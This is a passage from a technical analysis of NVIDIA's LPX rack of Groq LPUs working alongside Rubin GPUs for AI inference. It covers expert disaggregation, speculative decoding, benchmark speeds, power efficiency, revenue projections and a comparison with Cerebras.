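The batch gain is the increase in requests per attention GPU, and the overlap gain is the reduction in step time from running the experts elsewhere. The last factor is r/(r + 1), where r is the number of attention machines per expert machine. It accounts for the expert machines, which hold no caches and serve no users of their own. For Qwen3-235B with texts of about 16,000 tokens, the two gains multiply to 1.28. With eleven attention machines per expert machine, the speedup is 1.28 × 11/12, or 1.17.

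*AFD-Ledger* (2026) reports a less favorable result. AFD raised the feed-forward GPUs' arithmetic throughput from 27.9 to 84.3 percent of peak, but the whole system produced only 71 percent as many tokens as the best conventional one, because GPUs that ran only experts were no longer available for users' requests.

Fu and colleagues argue that chips like those in LPX would change the result, because the expert machines would no longer take up GPUs. In the Qwen3-235B example, the speedup would then be the full 1.28 times. They calculate that if the expert computation also took no time, AFD could reach 1.76 times the conventional output per GPU, or 2.48 times with speculative decoding.

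These estimates leave out the cost of the LPUs, because they divide output only by the number of GPUs. At one byte per weight, Qwen3-235B would fill 470 LPUs, or nearly two racks. The estimates also compare total output, whereas LPX is meant to increase the speed for each user. Fu and colleagues' decode steps took around 30 milliseconds, which gives each user about 33 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

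Hadidi's study counts the power of every chip. It models conventional systems and AFD under a 128-kilowatt limit and lets each use its best combination of chips. AFD had no reliable advantage in useful output per kilowatt. When each system used a single type of chip, the difference ranged from 10.4 percent in favor of the conventional system to 8.1 percent in favor of AFD, and Hadidi treats differences within 9 percent as inconclusive.

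However, LPX could not realistically have done well in this comparison. Its smallest model had 737 billion parameters and would need nearly six LPX racks. At KGI's figure of 11.1 kilowatts per tray, one full rack would already exceed 128 kilowatts. The main comparison also allowed 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second. Hadidi wrote the paper independently but worked for part of that time at d-Matrix, which makes a competing chip.

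The studies give good reason to doubt that AFD saves hardware when speed is unimportant. They provide little evidence on whether it can deliver several hundred tokens per second to each user at an acceptable cost, and no one has published measurements of AFD running on LPX and Rubin GPUs together.

### LPUs write drafts and GPUs check them

*Speculative decoding* saves time because a large model can check a small model's draft faster than it could generate the same tokens. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in one step, as in prefill, and reads the KV cache only once.

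In NVIDIA's version, LPX runs the small model and sends its draft to the large model on the GPUs. The large model computes its own prediction at each position and accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects. It replaces that token with its own and discards the rest. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the same step. LPX receives the result and continues from there. With the standard rule for accepting tokens, the final text has the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

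If the large model accepts each draft token with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, then

expected tokens per step = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

| Acceptance rate | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.31 | 2.47 |
| 80% | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.33 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.13 |

For example, with four draft tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, each step of the large model yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ 0.2 = 3.36 tokens. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. If they mean tokens beyond the one that every step produces, the acceptance rate with four draft tokens would be about 65 to 74 percent.

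Drafting time reduces the benefit, and an LPU can shorten it. Suppose the large model takes 10 milliseconds per step on GPUs, so on its own it would generate 100 tokens per second. The next table assumes an 80 percent acceptance rate, leaves out network delay and uses illustrative drafting times.

| Time per draft token | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms (small model on a GPU) | 240 tokens/s | 241 tokens/s |
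| 0.25 ms (small model on LPX) | 306 tokens/s | 361 tokens/s |

Doubling the length of the draft is worthwhile on LPX but gains nothing on the GPU, where the extra drafting takes as much time as it saves. Even with instant drafting, the expected number of tokens per step can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the maximum is five tokens per step, which limits this example to 500 tokens per second. Only a faster large model or better drafts could raise that limit.

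Checking five tokens in a mixture of experts may also require up to 40 different experts, instead of eight for one token, so the GPUs read more weights when they serve few users.

ServeTheHome considers drafting a good use for a single LPX rack because the large model can stay on the GPUs. A draft model the size of Llama 3 8B would need 16 LPUs to hold its weights at one byte per weight. A cache for 128,000 tokens would take 8.6 GB, so the rest of the rack's SRAM could hold caches for 13 users with texts of that length. Since NVIDIA says that only draft tokens cross the link, LPX presumably must also process each prompt for the draft model.

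Operators can combine drafting with AFD, which Fu and colleagues tested on GPUs. They simulated the draft model's results instead of running one, with about 1.8 accepted tokens per step. Checking four tokens at once quadrupled the work in the experts while adding little to attention. AFD's advantage for MiniMax-M2.5, a model with small experts, rose from almost nothing to as much as 8 percent. But each expert machine could serve fewer than half as many attention machines as before.

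### How Dynamo distributes the work

NVIDIA's Dynamo software decides which machines handle each request. A request first goes to GPUs for prefill. For decode, Dynamo factors in how quickly the user needs an answer and can send urgent requests through the LPUs and others through GPUs alone. It also sends the next message in a conversation to a machine that already has that conversation's KV cache, so the system doesn't have to rebuild or move it.

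NVIDIA also says Dynamo coordinates the AFD loop between GPUs and LPUs. Dynamo probably assigns the machines and memory beforehand and lets the chips exchange data directly, rather than making a new decision for every exchange. At 400 tokens per second, a model with 58 such layers has only 43 microseconds for each layer, including attention, the experts and both trips. In Fu and colleagues' system, making the GPUs wait for a CPU once per token added 14 milliseconds and cut output by 32 percent.

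### When a GPU rack alone is the better choice

NVIDIA recommends keeping work on Rubin GPUs when total output matters more than the speed of each answer. Its examples include processing documents in bulk and handling long texts for many users at once.

Memory capacity is rarely a reason to add LPX. One Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 TB of HBM, according to NVIDIA's May post. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight would leave nearly 20 TB for caches, enough for about 1,400 users at 14 GB of cache each.

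LPX also contributes little when prompts are long and answers are short, such as when a model reads a report and returns a one-word classification, because the GPUs handle the large model's prefill in all three of NVIDIA's pairings. In Hadidi's modeled systems, prefill used 38 to 85 percent of the power when none of the prompt was cached.

Smaller operators have a further reason to prefer GPUs, because running the experts of a trillion-parameter model on LPX takes about eight racks, even for a few users. Morethanmoore reported that Jensen Huang suggested at the March conference that up to 25 percent of an installation could be Groq chips. If that means a quarter of the racks, eight LPX racks would accompany 24 GPU racks. ServeTheHome notes that NVIDIA doesn't prescribe a ratio, and drafting or running a smaller model needs far fewer LPUs.

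GPUs are also easier to reassign when models or demand change. Hadidi calculated how much useful output an operator loses by committing early to a fixed arrangement of chips. The median loss was 36 percent, but it fell to 9 percent when the operator could change how the model was divided and how many of the same chips did each job. An NVL72 can switch between running prefill, attention and complete models. An LPX rack has fewer possible roles, and each change requires a newly compiled program.

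## Measured speed, efficiency and cost

On 21 August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, ran the first independent benchmark of LPX. Gemma 4 31B generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second for one user, with 100,000 tokens of text in its context. This was the fastest result Artificial Analysis had recorded for the model, according to StorageReview. It is good evidence of how fast the rack can run a small model for one user, but NVIDIA has published only projections for models with a trillion or more parameters.

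### One user on a private system

NVIDIA set up the test system in its own data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis sent it 50 requests, each after the previous answer was complete, and took the median speed. With 10,000 tokens of context instead of 100,000, the median was 3,382 tokens per second.

Ten times as much text made almost no difference to the speed, as one would expect from a rack that can read all its SRAM in 3.3 microseconds. NVIDIA expects the speed to hold for several hundred thousand tokens but has not published a test at that length.

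The next-fastest public service reached about 870 tokens per second, a quarter of the LPX result. That service was handling other customers' requests on the same hardware, while LPX handled one request at a time. Nobody has published a test of LPX under load or of the rival machine with a single user, so it is unclear how much of the fourfold lead comes from the hardware. NVIDIA nevertheless claims in a press release that AI agents in general respond four times faster on LPX.

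Most other services were much further behind. In early August, Artificial Analysis ranked SambaNova first among 11 providers of the same model, at 488 tokens per second, followed by Modular at 296 and FriendliAI at 139. Modular used the four-bit NVFP4 format, so it had less data to read per token than LPX did.

Reports disagree about where the test system was. Tom's Hardware places it in Google Cloud, while *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) credits the result to Groq's cloud service. NVIDIA's account is more reliable. Artificial Analysis usually sends its test requests from a Google Cloud server, which may explain Tom's Hardware's error.

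The speed of 3,431 tokens per second also doesn't include the wait for the first token, which Artificial Analysis measures separately. NVIDIA doesn't report that wait or say whether LPUs or GPUs processed the prompts.

An AI agent also spends time on work other than generating tokens, which limits how much LPX can speed it up. In NVIDIA's example, a coding agent writes 5,000 tokens. This takes 83 seconds at 60 tokens per second, roughly the speed of today's popular tools, and 1.5 seconds at the LPX speed. If the agent then spends 20 seconds running tests, the whole step drops from 103 seconds to 21.5, so it is about five times as fast even though the tokens arrive 57 times as fast.

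### Chips, number format and drafting

NVIDIA has not said how many LPUs ran the model. The weights need at least 62 chips at one byte per weight, or 124 at two bytes, so either version would fit in one rack. Using more chips would have left more room for the KV cache and allowed each layer to be split across more chips.

NVIDIA does not name the number format either. It says tests by both companies found "no loss of precision or model quality", which could mean that the LPUs used two-byte weights or that one-byte weights gave equally good answers.

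The format matters because services often trade accuracy for speed. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 services scored significantly below a reference copy of the same model that the company ran itself. The index covers six other models but not Gemma 4 31B, so no published scores support NVIDIA's statement.

NVIDIA also doesn't say whether it used speculative decoding. Its own results suggest that it did, at least in some tests.

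| Test of Gemma 4 31B on LPX | Run by | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens of context, median | Artificial Analysis | 3,382 | 296 µs |
| 100,000 tokens of context, median | Artificial Analysis | 3,431 | 291 µs |
| SPEED-Bench coding questions, median | NVIDIA | 4,767 | 210 µs |
| SPEED-Bench, fastest fifth of questions | NVIDIA | 5,520 or more | 181 µs or less |
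| Demonstration at Hot Chips | NVIDIA | 10,996 | 91 µs |

A fifth of the SPEED-Bench questions ran at least 16 percent faster than the median, although every decode step should take about the same time on a machine with a fixed schedule. Speculative decoding would explain the difference, because the large model accepts more draft tokens when the text is predictable. Code is often predictable, which would also explain why the coding test ran faster than the Artificial Analysis test. SPEED-Bench was designed to compare methods of speculative decoding.

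Part of the difference may come from how the testers counted tokens. Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Gemma's own tokenizer would give a somewhat different count. NVIDIA doesn't say how it counted tokens. A different tokenizer could easily change the result by a few percent, but probably not by the 39 percent that separates the two medians.

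The demonstration is the hardest result to interpret. Igor Arsovski, NVIDIA's vice president of hardware, called the figure "self-reported" on stage and told the audience that the aim was to get independent results they could trust. ServeTheHome describes it as the speed at which a single rack can decode, which could mean the total for several users. If it was for one user, each token took 91 microseconds, close to the 55 to 85 microseconds estimated earlier for a full decode step under ideal conditions. Real systems rarely get that close, so the rack was probably either producing several tokens per step or serving several users.

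All these speeds are far above those of earlier Groq hardware. Usami and colleagues measured 330 tokens per second for Llama 2 7B on Groq's first chip. In early August 2026, before any customer had LPX, Groq's cloud service ran the similar Llama 3.1 8B at 645 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Groq*. LPX was five times as fast as that with a model nearly four times as large. The tests used different numbers of chips and different software, so the improvement can't be credited to the new chip alone.

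### What GPUs achieve without LPX

The best recent measurements of large models come from MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, a benchmark that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026. It tests how well a service handles different numbers of simultaneous requests from AI agents that write code or do office tasks. The agents' contexts grow from a median of about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA recommends LPX for this kind of work.

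LPX apparently did not take part. NVIDIA's account of the results names only two of its GPU racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72 and the older GB300 NVL72 (NVIDIA, 2026). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* presents only Vera Rubin (Koparkar, 2026).

The GPU results are still the baseline that LPX has to improve on. The table combines NVIDIA's figures for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with two more Vera Rubin results from Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Those two results seem to belong to the same series of tests. The last column assumes that all three Vera Rubin results used the same 32 GPUs and 101 kilowatts of provisioned power, the supply set aside for the machine.

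| System | Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Per request | Total per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 485 |
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 410 |
| Vera Rubin | 5 | 804 | 161 | 8 |
| GB300 | 48 | 2,210 | 46 | 37 |

With five requests instead of 1,024, each user gets tokens four times as fast, but the GPUs produce only a fiftieth as many tokens per kilowatt. An operator would probably use fewer GPUs for so few users, which would make the drop smaller. The 90th-percentile wait for the first token fell from 9.2 seconds with 1,536 requests to 4.7 with 1,024 and 0.2 with five.

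NVIDIA reports slightly higher speeds per user than the table does: 50.4 tokens per second for Vera Rubin with 1,024 requests and 56.2 for GB300. This is probably because it averages the speeds of individual requests. Using these speeds, it claims more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The Vera Rubin results were still provisional when NVIDIA published them.

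### Thirty-five times the throughput per megawatt

NVIDIA claims that adding LPX to Vera Rubin NVL72 gives "up to 35x higher throughput per megawatt" for trillion-parameter models. According to Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure*, the comparison is with the previous generation of GPU rack, a Blackwell NVL72, without LPX. The claimed gain therefore includes the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin as well as the effect of the LPUs.

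*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early Vera Rubin samples running DeepSeek R1 had 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar of a GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell rack. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin's gain over the GB300 was up to 30 times in a test with a newer DeepSeek model and coding agents, at 160 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* confirms that such results are for the GPU rack, without LPUs.

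The figures of 35 and 30 use different models and compare different Blackwell systems, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that LPX adds only 17 percent. The results also depend heavily on the speed required for each user. As that speed rises, the older rack's output falls toward zero, so the ratio of a newer system's output to it can become very large. StorageReview notes that Vera Rubin's lead over GB300 widens this way in NVIDIA's own figures.

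On its product page, NVIDIA doesn't say at what speed the 35-fold gain applies. It probably applies near the premium service level, which targets 400 tokens per second per user. At 50 tokens per second, GPUs alone are already efficient, so LPX would add much less.

The figure is also a projection. In August, NVIDIA published another projected curve, for a hypothetical two-trillion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the Hot Chips talk did not cover how LPX performs with trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which are the main reason for pairing it with GPUs. No measurement of such a model on LPX seems to have appeared since.

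### Ten times the revenue

NVIDIA also projects up to ten times the revenue per watt. It calculates this by multiplying the tokens a data center could produce by an assumed price for each level of service.

| Level of service | Assumed price per million tokens | Model | Tokens in KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 |
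| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 |

A Premium token sells for 7.5 times as much as a High token, so an operator who moves a megawatt of hardware from High to Premium gains revenue as long as output falls by less than 87 percent. At the Ultra price, the break-even drop is 96 percent. GPUs alone would have trouble staying within these limits at high speed. A fiftyfold drop like the one in MLPerf would halve revenue even at the Ultra price. Much of the projected gain thus comes from selling tokens at prices that require more speed than the older hardware can deliver.

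The result depends on enough customers paying these prices. At $45 per million tokens, a single stream of 400 tokens per second costs about $65 per hour. A company might pay that for an agent that saves its programmers time, but few people would pay it for an ordinary chatbot.

Small models currently cost far less, even when they run fast. Groq's cloud service generated 891 tokens per second with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and charged $0.10 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. For Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest paid services in the early-August list charged $0.11 to $0.17. Providers have therefore not been able to charge high prices for speed alone, and NVIDIA's projection also depends on a very large model and long texts.

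Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, argued in August that cloud companies could sell fast tokens as a premium service, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is plausible, but more revenue doesn't necessarily mean more profit, and his argument leaves out the cost of the LPX racks. NVIDIA lists no price for them on its product page.

### Efficiency falls as the LPUs do more

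ServeTheHome reports that users get tokens up to five times as fast when LPX is added to the GPUs, and that the speed rises as the LPUs do more of the work. The performance curves NVIDIA showed at Hot Chips indicate that total output per watt falls as speed rises.

Patel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in March. They argue that a standalone LPU system is uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, because its SRAM holds only a few users' KV caches, so each user has to pay for a large part of the machine. They also expect customers to pay a large premium for speed, and see pairing LPUs with GPUs as a way to offer it at a lower cost.

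At the Artificial Analysis test's speed of 3,431 tokens per second, one user would receive 12.4 million tokens in an hour, which would earn the operator $2.10 at $0.17 per million. A full LPX rack drawing the 178 kilowatts estimated earlier would use about $14 of electricity in that hour, at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it would take seven such users to cover the electricity alone. The rack has room for several copies of this model and can work on several requests at once, so seven users may well be possible, but the operator also has to pay for the hardware.

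Having many users matters even more with a very large model. Keeping two trillion one-byte weights in SRAM takes 16 LPX racks, which would draw about 2.8 megawatts at full load. If ten people used the system at 400 tokens per second each, it would produce 1.4 tokens per second per kilowatt, less than a fifth of what the GPUs achieved with five requests in MLPerf. It would need nearly 60 users to match the GPUs, even without counting the power of the GPUs that compute attention. With several hundred users, LPX would produce more tokens per kilowatt than the GPUs did, provided it could maintain the same speed for each user.

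In a May post, NVIDIA argues that LPX with Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first platform that can serve this kind of work economically. Judging by the calculation above, this can be true for a large provider with steady demand. It is much less likely for a company that wants fast answers from a trillion-parameter model for a small group of its staff.

### First customers

Nebius plans to offer LPX through Token Factory, its service for running models. StorageReview reports that developers will be able to keep using the same programming interface. Harris said in August that Nebius would install the LPX racks alongside Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs and bring them online later in 2026. The announcement included no performance results from Nebius.

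Groq, the other early customer, only repeats NVIDIA's speed figures in its announcement. Independent tests of either service would be more informative than the August benchmark because they would test the hardware while many customers were sharing it.

NVIDIA's December tests of decision models with cybersecurity companies are the closest thing to customer results so far. Besides the results for Gemma 4 31B, NVIDIA reports about 17 times lower latency for ModernBERT, a small language model, and about 30 times faster decisions with Clef 27B, an open decision model from Cloudflare, on texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 30-fold figure comes from the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post, while the main text gives a maximum of 20 times.

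These results are weak evidence of how LPX compares with Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA describes the comparison hardware as setups common in the cybersecurity industry, which may mean a single older GPU. A decision also resembles prefill more than decode, because the model reads a whole text and returns one result. Running 8,000 tokens through 27 billion weights takes about 430 trillion operations. An H100 GPU would need at least 200 milliseconds, and a full LPX rack at least 1.4 milliseconds. If the comparison was between these two, the rack's greater arithmetic capacity could explain the entire gain without any advantage from SRAM.

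### Cerebras

Cerebras, the other main company that runs large models from SRAM, makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 chip, the processor in the CS-3 machine, has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. That equals the capacity of 88 LPUs and the bandwidth of 140. Data can also often stay on one chip where LPX has to send it between chips.

ServeTheHome thinks the second-place service in the August benchmark ran on a Cerebras CS-3, though NVIDIA did not name the service. If so, Cerebras must have added the model or sped it up that month, because Cerebras was not among the three fastest services in the early-August list.

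| Machine | Model | Tokens per second per user | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Private system, one request at a time |
| Cerebras CS-3, according to ServeTheHome | Gemma 4 31B | 870 | Public service |
| Cerebras CS-4, according to Hart | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,100–2,500 | Company's claim |
| Cerebras | OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode | 750 | Speed OpenAI promises |

Cerebras looks stronger with the larger Llama model. Generating 2,100 tokens per second with 70 billion weights means applying 147 trillion weights per second for one user, compared with 106 trillion in the LPX test. This comparison doesn't account for speculative decoding, which can raise either figure. Hart attributes the speed to the CS-4, a new machine that Cerebras unveiled at Hot Chips. But Cerebras had already announced 2,100 tokens per second with an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 2024,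 so the figures may come from the older machine.

The large difference between the two Cerebras results is a good reason not to treat 870 tokens per second as the limit of the company's hardware. The software for this model, or the number of customers sharing the service, could have reduced the speed. A fair comparison would run the same model on both machines with the same number of users.

Cerebras seems to be ahead for now with large commercial models. 凤凰网 reports that Cerebras hardware supports OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode, and Hart identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. LPX has no comparable public result. NVIDIA's premium example assumes 400 tokens per second for a two-trillion-parameter model, but OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so that figure can't be compared directly with the speed on Cerebras.

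Amazon's cloud division combines Cerebras's WSE-3 with its own Trainium 3 chips, according to a summary on daily.dev, and 凤凰网 reports that AMD plans to integrate Cerebras chips with its racks. LPX will therefore have to compete with other combined systems as well as with GPUs.
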